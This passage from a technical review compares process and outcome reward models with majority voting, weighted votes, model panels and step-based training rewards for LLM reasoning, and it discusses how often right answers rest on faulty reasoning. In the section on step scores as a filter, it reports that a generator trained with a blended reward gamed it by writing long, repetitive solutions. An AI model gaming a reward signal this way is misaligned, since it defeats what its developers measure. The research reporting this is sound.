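Lightman and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues all selected solutions with either an ORM or a PRM, never both together. Their results show which is better alone, but not whether a PRM adds information to an ORM. An ORM and a PRM with equal accuracy could be right on the same questions or on different ones. With solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, the discriminative ORM and PRM were each right on about 65 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions, and the oracle on 86 per cent, so an ideal choice between the ORM's and the PRM's selections could gain anything from 0 to about 21 points.

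The generative ORM's lead also does not show that process reward models add no information, since a weaker verifier can still add some. Lee and colleagues have released their trained verifiers and the solutions they scored, so other researchers could test whether process reward models do.

### Scores before the solution ends

A PRM that adds no information to an ORM's score for a finished solution can still be useful during generation. After step three of ten, there is no finished solution for an ORM to score, but a PRM's step scores can help decide which step to keep. This kind of search also changes which solutions are generated, so the oracle's accuracy on a fixed candidate pool no longer limits the accuracy that selection can reach.

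Suppose a task takes ten steps, the generator gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. A single attempt succeeds 35 per cent of the time. If the generator writes three full solutions and a perfect verifier picks one, the success rate is 72 per cent. If the generator writes three candidates for each step and a perfect verifier picks one before the next step, the success rate is 99 per cent, and the generator still writes only 30 steps. But this advantage depends on a very reliable step verifier. If each choice has a 5 per cent chance of leaving a wrong step, the success rate falls to 60 per cent, which is lower than the 72 per cent from perfect selection among full solutions.

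Real PRMs have not shown such a large advantage in maths. Zhang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter generator write eight candidates for each step and used their 72-billion-parameter PRM to keep the best. This solved 66.6 per cent of problems on average, while the 72-billion-parameter ORM, choosing among eight finished solutions, solved 66.5. The search never revisited a choice, so one bad step could spoil a solution. The team suggests that search may work better with backtracking or with value models, since a correct step does not always lead to a solution. Rollout labels, which they criticise as a measure of whether a step is correct, may therefore suit search well.

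For agents, the best recent evidence comes from Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. Their verifier is a prompted language model rather than a trained PRM. An ordinary LLM judge outputs one rating, so it often gives two solutions the same one. Kwok and colleagues instead read the probability $p(v_g)$ that the model assigns to each possible rating $v_g$ and take the average:

$$R = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

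Here $\phi(v_g)$ is the numerical value of the rating $v_g$, and $G$ is the number of ratings on the scale. For example, a judge might assign one solution a 60 per cent probability of a 4 and a 40 per cent probability of a 5, and another solution probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent. An ordinary judge, which reports only the most likely rating, would give both solutions a 4, while the weighted averages are 4.4 and 4.1. The full method also averages over repeated evaluations and several criteria, and compares candidates in pairs.

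On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, an ordinary judge gave both runs the same score in 27 per cent of comparisons. The averaged ratings never tied, and were higher for the successful run in 74.7 per cent of pairs with one evaluation and 77.5 per cent with sixteen. Using the verifier to choose among five finished runs by GPT-5.5 raised the share of tasks solved from 83.1 to 86.5 per cent. An oracle that picked a successful run whenever there was one would have reached 92.1 per cent.

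Kwok and colleagues also used the verifier to choose among several proposed actions at each step of a run. With nine proposals instead of one, success rose from 48.7 to 55.7 per cent on TauBench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, and from 49.8 to 54.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Three proposals gave most of the gain on TauBench, raising success to 54.0 per cent. These results show that scoring actions during a run can improve an agent, but not that it works better than choosing among finished runs. In a separate Terminal-Bench experiment, choosing among 20 finished runs raised success from 52.6 to 67.4 per cent. The two experiments used different agents and generated different amounts of output, and the paper does not compare the two uses of the verifier on equal terms.

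A user could also use early scores to spot a failing run and stop it. Kwok and colleagues scored partial runs on Terminal-Bench and measured how consistently the score rose from step to step. The rank correlation between step number and score was 0.85 for successful runs and 0.77 for failed ones. The score rose almost as steadily in failed runs, so a rising score is poor evidence of success. The level of the score may be more useful, since a failed run's score can rise steadily and still stay low, as in one example in the paper. A direct test would compare the scores of successful and failed runs of the same task after the same number of steps.

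The same kind of progress score can serve as a reward in training. Kwok and colleagues added it to the usual reward for success on a simulated robot task. The robot reached the same success rates with about 1.8 times fewer practice steps, and its final success rate was 76 per cent instead of 69.

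## Reward models compared with agreement among answers

A developer who samples many solutions for a reward model to score can also take a majority vote over their final answers, which requires no training and almost no extra computation. This vote already predicts correctness well, so a process reward model has to improve on it by enough to justify the added training and computation.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how well agreement among a model's answers predicts correctness. Eight open models each answered 1,171 maths, science and general-knowledge problems eight times. Agreement predicted correctness with an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.90, depending on the model, partly because models agree more on easy problems. Althoubi also fitted a predictor that combined agreement with five other signals from the generator, such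 as solution length and the probability of the answer's tokens. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, this predictor did no better than agreement alone.

A PRM can select answers better than a vote does, and its scores can improve the vote when used as weights. Only the second result shows that the PRM adds information to the vote. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) applies this test to a model's verdicts on its own solutions, and measures what the verdicts add by the gap between the weighted and plain votes. A verifier that only recognises easy problems would show no gain on this test, because it would give every answer to a problem the same weight and leave the vote unchanged.

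### When weighting changes the winner

As the pool grows, a plain vote settles on the generator's most common answer, and further samples stop helping. Suppose a solution reaches the right answer with probability $p_c$ and the most common wrong answer with probability $p_w$, and the verifier's average scores for these solutions are $\bar v_c$ and $\bar v_w$. In a large pool, the weighted vote prefers the right answer to this rival if

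$$\frac{\bar v_c}{\bar v_w} > \frac{p_w}{p_c}$$

If 30 per cent of solutions are right and 45 per cent share one mistake, the right solutions win a weighted vote only if their average score is more than 1.5 times that of the solutions sharing the mistake. Average scores of 0.9 and 0.7 would not be enough. Weighting therefore changes the result only when the plain vote is fairly close or the verifier gives wrong solutions very low scores.

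*Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that a weighted vote can keep failing however many answers are sampled, even with exact scores. The result depends on answers of intermediate quality. For example, if a half-right answer scores 0.5 and is four times as common as the best answer, which scores 1, the half-right answer gets twice the total weight and wins. If every answer were either right or wrong, exact scores of 1 and 0 would prevent this, but real PRMs often give wrong solutions scores well above 0.

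The strength of the weights matters too. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a vote with an adjustable strength. It first standardises each score $r_i$ by the pool's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then gives each answer $a$ the total

$$S(a) = \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}, \qquad z_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

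A very large temperature $\tau$ makes all weights equal and gives a plain vote. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the highest-scoring solution takes all the weight, which gives best-of-N.

Suppose two right solutions score 0.9 and 0.8, and three solutions with the same wrong answer score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The verifier has ranked both right solutions above all the wrong ones, yet an ordinary weighted vote picks the wrong answer by 1.8 to 1.7. The right answer wins with 78 per cent of the weight when $\tau = 1$, but loses with 49 per cent when $\tau = 5$. Even if an ordinary weighted vote gains nothing from a verifier, the scores may still contain information that a better-fitted weighting would use.

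Weights can also come from the generator. The method in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts each solution off partway, has the generator finish it again, and gives more weight to answers that recur. For problems with one right and one wrong answer, the paper proves that this improves on a plain vote if right answers recur more often than wrong ones. A PRM-weighted vote should therefore be compared with weights like these, which need no reward model, as well as with a plain vote.

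### PRMs that select alone

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) had twelve PRMs select from the same eight solutions to each problem in four maths benchmarks. They repeated the test with eleven PRMs and a weaker generator. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Selection method | Solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Solutions by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (one solution, without random sampling) | 66.7 | 47.1 |
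| Majority vote of eight | 68.7 | 53.2 |
| PRMs, lowest to highest | 68.3 to 70.1 | 53.2 to 57.5 |
| Oracle | 75.7 | 65.0 |

With the Qwen generator, two PRMs did worse than the vote, one tied with it and nine did better. The best closed about 20 per cent of the gap between the vote and the oracle. Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM was one of the two that reached 70.1. Most of its lead came from OlympiadBench, where it scored 47.6 per cent, compared with 43.0 for the vote. On the other three benchmarks it was within a point of the vote.

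With the Llama generator, the best PRM closed about 36 per cent of the gap. The ranking of the PRMs also changed. EurusPRM-Stage1 tied for last on Qwen's solutions but beat Alibaba's PRM by 56.7 to 55.4 on Llama's. How a PRM compares with voting therefore depends on the generator as well as the PRM.

The larger gains with Llama may come partly from the PRMs' base models. Several of the PRMs, including the two that Ding and colleagues trained, start from Qwen maths models of about the same size as the Qwen generator. A single solution by that generator was right 66.7 per cent of the time, which is more often than an oracle would be if it picked the best of Llama's eight solutions. A developer with access to such a model would get more correct answers by having it solve the problems than by having it grade Llama's solutions.

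The same caution applies to Sun and colleagues' results. On 500 MATH problems, their PRM beat a vote over eight solutions by up to 10.4 points with MetaMath-Mistral-7B as generator and 11.2 points with Muggle-Math-13B. The PRM started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is much stronger at maths than either generator.

Ding and colleagues also tested one of their PRMs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. When choosing among eight solutions, the PRM scored 39.4 per cent and the vote scored 37.3 per cent. The difference, about four questions, is too small to show that a maths PRM selects better than a vote in science.

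### PRM scores as vote weights

In a smaller comparison, Ding and colleagues used their two PRMs' scores to weight the votes over Qwen's solutions. Average accuracy was 68.7 per cent with the plain vote and between 69.3 and 70.2 per cent with the weighted vote, depending on the PRM and on whether its minimum or last step score set the weight. The PRMs therefore added 0.6 to 1.5 points, although Ding and colleagues report no error bars for these differences. Selecting by the better PRM's minimum score alone reached 70.1 per cent, so adding the vote to that PRM gained only 0.1 points.

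In the clearest test, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *MedPRMBench*, a benchmark of 6,500 medical questions, each with a sound solution and one containing constructed errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter PRM on 6,870 further questions. It reached a PRMScore of 86.6 on the benchmark, compared with 75.4 for GPT-5.4, the best prompted model.

The team then had three generators each write 64 solutions per question for 1,273 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, and 4,183 from MedMCQA. Every question had four options. The PRM scored all of the roughly one million solutions, and the team weighted each one by its lowest step score.

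| Generator | Questions | Majority vote | PRM alone | PRM-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 75.10 | 73.06 | 76.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedMCQA | 62.59 | 61.22 | 62.85 |
| Meerkat-8B | MedQA | 75.81 | 70.07 | 76.04 |
| Meerkat-8B | MedMCQA | 62.71 | 60.46 | 63.23 |
| UltraMedical-8B | MedQA | 78.00 | 78.79 | 79.10 |
| UltraMedical-8B | MedMCQA | 66.24 | 65.67 | 66.77 |

Weighting helped in all six settings, by 0.24 points (three more correct answers) to 1.10 points (14 more). The average gain over all the questions was 0.52 points. After a Holm correction, which makes the test stricter for multiple comparisons, only the largest gain was significant (adjusted $p = 0.04$). The consistent gains suggest a real effect, but the six results are not independent because the settings share a PRM and two sets of questions.

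Used alone, the PRM did worse than the vote in five of the six settings, by as much as 5.7 points. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) offers a reason in its discussion of a score based on a model's hidden states. Scattered errors tend to cancel out in a vote, but not when the answer with the highest score is selected. The medical PRM slightly improves the vote when combined with it, which a test of the PRM alone would have missed.

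The gain was small even though the conditions favoured the PRM. Its benchmark drew on MedQA and MedMCQA, and its PRMScore there was far above that of any prompted model. But errors that language models insert deliberately may differ from those that generators make by accident. The PRM also missed about a quarter of the wrong steps on its own benchmark, more than several prompted models did, so some wrong solutions probably kept high weights. The team tested only weights proportional to the score, so other ways of using the PRM might add more than the half-point average.

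### Confidence scores as vote weights

Althoubi tested weighted votes on a much larger scale, in 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models and five benchmarks. Weighting did not significantly beat a plain vote in any of them after a Holm correction. Even without the correction, only five combinations had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

However, none of the weights came from a PRM. Six methods each used one signal from the generator, such as token entropy, solution length or the number of hedging words, and the seventh combined all six. A generator's confidence may reflect the same mistake that produced its answer, whereas a PRM can have a different base model and be trained on step labels. The result is therefore evidence against confidence weighting but not against PRM weighting.

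Confidence weights may still add a little. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5 per cent of cases, so the weights changed an average of only 3.6 decisions per combination. A combination would have needed at least 13 changes, all of them improvements, to be significant after correction. Where the two votes differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3 per cent of cases. If the plain vote was right in the rest, the average gain was about 0.2 percentage points, too small to matter much in practice.

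Some confidence signals can also mislead. In the fitted combination, a higher probability for the answer's tokens counted in favour of an answer when Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode was off, but against it when the mode was on. Althoubi suggests that a long chain of reasoning commits the model to an answer before it writes it, so the probability reflects that commitment rather than whether the answer is correct.

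Comparing the same models with reasoning off and on also shows where a PRM might still help. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same MATH problem matched rose from 38 to 51 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and it rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five benchmarks. The average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent. Reasoning models therefore leave fewer problems on which a verifier could improve the result, but their wrong answers are more likely to agree, and a PRM can then make the right answer win the vote only by scoring the shared wrong answer much lower.

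### A panel of other models

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, chose solutions using agreement between different models instead of agreement among one model's answers. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. A panel of three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates. A candidate received one point for each panel member that reached the same answer, and the candidate with the most points won. Ties went to the answer that was more common among the 12 candidates.

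Four trained verifiers picked answers from the same candidates: Alibaba's two Qwen PRMs, the outcome reward model AceMath-72B, and ThinkPRM-14B, a generative PRM from Khalifa and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the number of problems in brackets. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students.

| Selector | MATH (500) | AIME 2024 (30) | AIME 2025 (30) | GPQA (198) |
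|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the 12 | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| AceMath-72B (ORM) | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| Panel | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Oracle | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

On MATH, all three PRMs did worse than the plain vote. Pooled AUC was again a poor guide to selection. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM had the highest pooled AUC of the four verifiers (0.86), but AceMath, with 0.78, selected correct answers more often. The panel beat each PRM significantly ($p \le 0.014$), but its five-problem lead over AceMath was not significant ($p = 0.14$).

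On AIME 2024, the panel and AceMath both matched the oracle, getting 17 of the 30 problems right, while the vote got 11. Liu's one-sided bootstrap test gives $p = 0.001$ for the panel's lead over the vote. This p-value overstates the evidence from so few problems. A selector that matches the oracle gets right every problem that the vote does, so the panel had six wins and no losses against the vote, and an exact one-sided sign test gives $p = 0.016$. On AIME 2025, the panel got 12 problems right and the vote got 10, but an appendix reports 33.3 per cent for the same panel, which would be 10 problems, the same as the vote.

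GPQA is the main evidence that the panel does better outside maths. On it, the panel significantly beat the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, AceMath and ThinkPRM ($p \le 0.025$), but not the larger Qwen PRM or the plain vote, which it led by about five questions. The scores are also strangely low. In Althoubi's study, the much smaller Qwen3-32B answered 57 per cent of GPQA questions correctly with reasoning off and 69 per cent with it on. Grading problems may have affected the comparison. Liu reports grading answers by matching option letters, but the paper's examples of GPQA errors are free-form answers, such as an energy given in the wrong unit. The whole panel also seemed to share a wrong answer on six questions, but on two of them the answer was correct and the grader had rejected its wording.

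The panel's advantage over voting is better supported than its advantage over trained verifiers. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the generator, the panel scored 83.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 63.3 per cent for the vote, and led by 6.6 points on GPQA ($p = 0.006$). Liu did not run the four trained verifiers on these candidate answers.

### Predicting a panel's accuracy

Liu explains the panel's results with a model that has three main inputs: the members' average accuracy $a$, the correlation $\rho$ between their errors, and the probability $s$ that a wrong member gives the most common wrong answer. Each problem has its own chance $p$ that a member solves it, drawn from a beta distribution:

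$$p \sim \text{Beta}\big(ak,\,(1-a)k\big), \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

A high correlation spreads the distribution out, so that most problems are either easy for everyone or hard for everyone. Let $C$ be the number of members that are right in a panel of $M$, and $A$ the number that give the common wrong answer. All other wrong answers are assumed to differ. The panel is right when at least one member is right and the common wrong answer has no more votes than the right one:

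$$P(\text{panel right}) = \sum_{c=1}^{M} P(C=c)\; P(A \le c \mid C=c)$$

Given $C=c$, $A$ follows a binomial distribution with $M-c$ trials and probability $s$. If four members are each right 70 per cent of the time and $s = 0.5$, the panel is right 95 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but 82 per cent when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that all four are wrong, in which case no vote can select the right answer, rises from 0.8 to 12 per cent.

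Measured correlations favour mixed panels. The average was 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different developers. The model can also predict how often all members will agree on one wrong answer:

$$P(\text{all agree and are wrong}) = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}$$

The figure is 0.8 per cent in the example with correlated errors. Liu observed 3.0 per cent on GPQA and 14.3 per cent on the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro. With a single $s$, the prediction for MMLU-Pro was 41 per cent, which is too high because models make several common mistakes there. Liu replaced $s$ with the measured shares of up to six wrong answers, which lowered the prediction to 15.5 per cent.

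With this change, the predicted accuracy of a panel answering directly was too high on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 2.8 points and by almost 10 on AIME 2025. One likely cause is that the formula counts every tie as a win for the right answer. Breaking ties at random would lower the 82 per cent in the example to 77. Liu calls the model "parameter-free" because nothing in it is fitted to the panel's accuracy, but its inputs come from labelled answers to the problems in question. After labelling a few hundred problems, a developer could use it to estimate how a panel will do on similar ones, but not to predict accuracy in a new field without labels.

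### Whether the panel comparison is fair

All the selectors in Liu's study chose from the same 12 candidates, but the trained verifiers had only the problem and the candidates' text, while the panel also had three new solutions from large, recent models. When the panel and the generator answered AIME 2024 directly by majority vote, they got 70.0 per cent right, although the 12 candidates included a right answer to only 56.7 per cent of the problems. The panel was therefore a better solver than the generator, which explains part of its success as a selector.

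The panel also used more compute than a PRM, because each panel member writes a full solution while a PRM needs only one pass over each candidate. Extra compute alone does not explain the panel's lead over voting, since a vote over 32 samples from Qwen3-235B reached only 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024. But a developer who can call three other strong models could instead use the best one alone, and Liu acknowledges that the panel's vote does not beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability. The study also does not show whether a panel member would have been more useful as a judge than as a solver, because its only LLM judge was the generator scoring its own solutions.

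Most importantly, Liu never combined a PRM with the vote or the panel, so the results don't show whether a PRM adds information to either. Weighting the vote over the 12 candidates by PRM score would have required no new scores. A PRM could also break the panel's ties, which are common with only three members. Alternatively, a regression could predict correctness from the panel's points, the vote share and the PRM score. On MATH, the panel fell short of the oracle by only ten problems, so a PRM could have added at most two points. On GPQA, it fell short by 34 questions, or 17 points, which leaves more room for a PRM that works outside maths.

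## What step checking adds when the final answer can be checked

When a developer knows the right answer to a problem, no reward model can add information about whether a solution reached it, but a PRM can still add information about whether the reasoning is sound. The comparisons so far were about whether the final answer was correct, so the soundness of the reasoning needs its own labels.

Let $Y$ again be 1 if the final answer is right, and let $Z$ be 1 if every step of the reasoning is valid. The useful quantity is then what a new score $T$ tells about $Z$ among solutions that pass the answer check. Its upper limit depends on the share $m$ of right answers that rest on faulty reasoning:

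$$I(Z; T \mid Y=1, S) \;\le\; -m\log_2 m - (1-m)\log_2(1-m)$$

If 3.4 per cent of right answers have faulty reasoning, a PRM can add at most 0.21 bits per solution. At 26 per cent, the limit is 0.83 bits. In the lamp problem, candidates A and C both pass the answer check, and the PRM is used to tell them apart.

### How often right answers hide faulty reasoning

Uesato and colleagues had annotators look for mistakes in 200 correctly answered GSM8K problems per model. The best earlier system, PaLM-540B with a majority vote, had faulty reasoning in 14.0 per cent of its right answers. Their own best system, a generator trained and reranked with an ORM, had 3.4 per cent, and the matching PRM system had 3.8 per cent, so the improvement over PaLM-540B does not show that step labels are necessary. The 0.4-point gap is weak evidence that the ORM system is better, because its figure would be 0 if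 a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it and 6.8 per cent if one was enough.

Their results also show that two systems can have similar error rates on final answers but very different rates of faulty reasoning. One generator imitated human solutions. Another started from five worked examples and trained only on whether its final answers were right. With an ORM selecting from their samples, the first got 14.8 per cent of final answers wrong and the second 16.6 per cent. The reasoning was faulty in 4.4 per cent of the first generator's right answers and 12.4 per cent of the second's. In one such solution, the second generator calculates a two-day total by writing that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplying by two.

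A flawed derivation can more easily reach the right answer on university-level problems. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, collected many models' solutions to 2,500 science, engineering and maths problems. Human annotators found a right answer with a flawed derivation in 17.0 per cent of all the solutions, so the share among right answers must be higher. One example in the paper uses the formula for a circle's circumference to find its area, and gets the right answer because both formulas give 4π when the radius is 2.

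The PRIME benchmark contains 2,530 solutions labelled by 18 experts. Some reach the correct answer through a flawed derivation. Four verifiers built mainly to compare final answers detected the flaw in 5 to 12 per cent of these cases, while four general models prompted to check the derivation detected it in 22 to 46 per cent. These rates are low partly because Wang and colleagues kept only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the eight, had given inconsistent results over repeated attempts. They did not report the strongest judges' results on this subset or test any standard PRM.

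The benchmark also shows that answer checks can be unreliable. Math-Verify, a program that compares mathematical expressions, agreed with the experts on the final answer for only 67.7 per cent of items, while the best LLM judge agreed on 91.8 per cent. In one case the program failed to match "4pi" with "4π". When a check makes such mistakes, another verifier can still add information about the answer itself.

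Models reach the right answer for bad reasons much more often when judging preferences than when solving maths problems. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied generative reward models that write a critique of two responses and choose one. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each critique with a human one. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed in 26 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On 500 MATH problems, the mismatch between answer and reasoning was "extremely low" for every model. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, since a judge with two options can guess right half the time.

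Even in maths, a correct final answer can come with an invalid proof. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), people checked the proofs behind correct final answers to competition problems. Only 59.5 per cent of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 came with a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had similar final-answer accuracy but quite different rates of valid proofs, so answer accuracy could not have been used to rank the three models by their ability to write proofs.

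Newer models also produce right answers without justifying them. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) rates proofs on qualities other than correctness, such as simplicity. When solutions needed only the right final answer to be included in the ratings, Gemini 3 Flash gained most from solutions that did not justify the answer. Filtering out wrong final answers removed only part of the distortion that incorrect solutions caused in the ratings.

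| Solutions with right answers | Who judged the reasoning | Share with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, generator imitating human solutions, majority vote | human annotators | 11.4% |
| GSM8K, generator trained on answers alone, majority vote | human annotators | 19.8% |
| ProcessBench, GSM8K subset | experts | 3.5% |
| ProcessBench, Omni-MATH subset | experts | 51.8% |
| Competition problems, o3 | human judges of proofs | 40.5% |
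| Choices between two responses, three models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, using human critiques | 26–44% |

### Why the rates differ

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of a generator's solutions is sound and always reaches the right answer, while each faulty solution reaches it with probability $\epsilon$. The share of right answers with faulty reasoning is then

$$m = \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

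The chance that a faulty solution reaches the right answer, $\epsilon$, depends on the task. If half the solutions are sound, raising $\epsilon$ from 2 to 50 per cent raises $m$, the share of right answers that come from faulty solutions, from 2 to 33 per cent. The share of solutions that are sound, $\alpha$, depends on the generator and the difficulty of the problems. With $\epsilon$ fixed at 2 per cent, $m$ is 0.2 per cent when $\alpha$ is 90 per cent, but 28 per cent when $\alpha$ is 5 per cent. On hard problems, many of the right answers can therefore be lucky even if faulty solutions rarely reach them.

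The measured value of $m$ also depends on how solutions are labelled. An expert reading a proof may reject a missing justification that a checker looking for false statements would pass. A critique that differs from the human one may still contain a valid reason. Some solutions contain a mistake that is later corrected, so the argument ends soundly despite a wrong step. A developer who wants to know how much a PRM could add should therefore measure $m$ on their own generator and problems, using the standard of soundness that matters for the application.

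### One reward for every step

Developers who train a generator by reinforcement learning usually know the answers to the training problems. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the generator writes $G$ solutions to a problem and an answer check gives each a reward $r_i$. The advantage of a solution, which determines how strongly training favours or discourages it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

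Every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If two of eight solutions are right, every step in those two gets +1.73 and every step in the other six gets −0.58. The false rule in candidate C would get as much credit as the sound steps in candidate A, and a good opening to a failed solution would be penalised. Over many problems, useful steps occur more often in successful solutions, so the model can still learn which steps work, but it needs many samples to do so.

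If all $G$ solutions sampled for a problem pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal. For a generator that solves the problem with probability $p$, the chance of this is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight samples, it is 0.8 per cent when $p$ is 0.5, but 66 per cent when $p$ is 0.05. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that every sample failed on 45.6 per cent of MATH problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share was 82.9 per cent on DAPO-MATH, a harder set, and one pass of GRPO training lowered it only to 78.2 per cent.

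Step scores could help with both problems and could also stop training from rewarding lucky answers. The simplest way is to give a reward only if both the answer and the reasoning pass. In the PRIME study, Wang and colleagues compared this with rewarding right answers alone, using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge in both conditions. Requiring sound reasoning as well raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 37.1 to 41.7 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 43.2 to 47.1 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter one. However, the larger model's accuracy on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, fell from 41.3 to 31.6 per cent. The tests measured only final answers, so they do not show whether the models' reasoning improved. Some of the gain may also have come from rejecting wrong answers that the judge would otherwise have accepted.

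### Step scores as progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They estimate this chance with a prover, a model that tries to complete the solution from each point. Let $V^\mu(s)$ be the chance that prover $\mu$ succeeds from partial solution $s$, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ the chance after step $a$. The progress is

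$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

Setlur and colleagues train a PRM, which they call a process advantage verifier, to predict how much each step changes the chance of success, and add its scores to the outcome reward. Suppose one step lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.55 and another, from a different partial solution, raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. A PRM trained on rollout labels would score the first step higher, because it leaves the higher chance of success, while a process advantage verifier would score the second higher.

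The prover has to differ from the generator $\pi$. On average, answer-only training already weights each step by $Q^\pi$. Subtracting $V^\pi$ does not change the average update, because $V^\pi$ is the same for every possible next step. Adding $c$ times the generator's own progress therefore only multiplies the average update by $1+c$, although a good estimate of that progress could still reduce noise when there are few samples.

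An overly strong prover is no better. It can solve the problem from almost any point, so even a useless restatement of the question leaves its chance of success unchanged. An overly weak prover fails from everywhere. The paper proves a lower bound on the improvement from one idealised training update, where $C$ is a positive constant that includes the learning rate:

$$\text{improvement} \;\ge\; C\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[A^\mu(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\!\left[A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\right]\right)$$

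The variance is large when the prover distinguishes clearly between the generator's possible steps. The second term is negative when the prover and the generator tend to disagree about which steps help. A weak prover can therefore improve a stronger generator.

One way to build a prover is to let the generator make $K$ attempts and count them as a success if any is correct. If the generator succeeds 10 per cent of the time after one step and 2 per cent after another, four attempts raise the chances of success to 34 and 8 per cent, which widens the gap. With 200 attempts, both chances exceed 98 per cent and the gap nearly disappears.

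In tests on MATH with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, training with progress rewards raised final accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over training with outcome rewards alone. The smaller model needed only about a sixth as many samples to match the accuracy it reached with outcome rewards alone. The best prover for both models was a 2-billion-parameter model, which they soon surpassed during training.

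Like rollout labels, these rewards do not measure whether a step is sound. Setlur and colleagues argue that a generator may even need to write incorrect steps to find an answer.

### Step scores as a filter

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye et al., 2025) uses PRM scores to choose which solutions to train on, while the reward still depends only on the answer. Its method, PROF, samples more solutions than it needs, separates the right from the wrong, and keeps as close to an equal number of each as possible. If six of eight solutions are right and PROF keeps four, it keeps two right and two wrong. Among the right solutions, it keeps those with the highest average step score, after a penalty for having only one step or too many. One version randomly picks which wrong solutions to keep, and another ranks them by step score too.

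The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five maths benchmarks. The blended reward adds the average step score to the answer reward.

| Generator | Answer-only GRPO | Blended reward | PROF, filtering right solutions | PROF, filtering both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

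Filtering only the correct solutions improved accuracy with all three generators, by 0.7 to 3.0 points. Filtering both correct and incorrect solutions did worse than GRPO with the Llama generator. Blending did worse than GRPO with all three, and the generator learned to raise its average step score by writing long, repetitive solutions.

Ye and colleagues also measured how well the filter finds faulty reasoning. Among the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's solutions that reached the right answer, Claude judged 26.3 per cent to be flawed. Discarding the half of these solutions with the lowest PRM step scores removed 65.9 per cent of the flawed ones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from discarding half at random. This lowered the flawed share from 26 to 18 per cent. If Claude's judgments are correct, the keep-or-discard decision provides about 0.03 bits of information about whether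 a solution's reasoning is sound, out of a possible 0.83. The full scores may provide more.

After training, Claude found flawed reasoning in 8 per cent of the GRPO model's right answers and 6 per cent of the PROF model's. The figure before training was 26.3 per cent. The problems differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that answer-only training produced most of the improvement. Uesato and colleagues saw no such benefit when they applied answer-only training to a generator that already imitated human solutions. The share of its right answers with faulty reasoning went from 11.4 to 12.1 per cent, a change within the noise.

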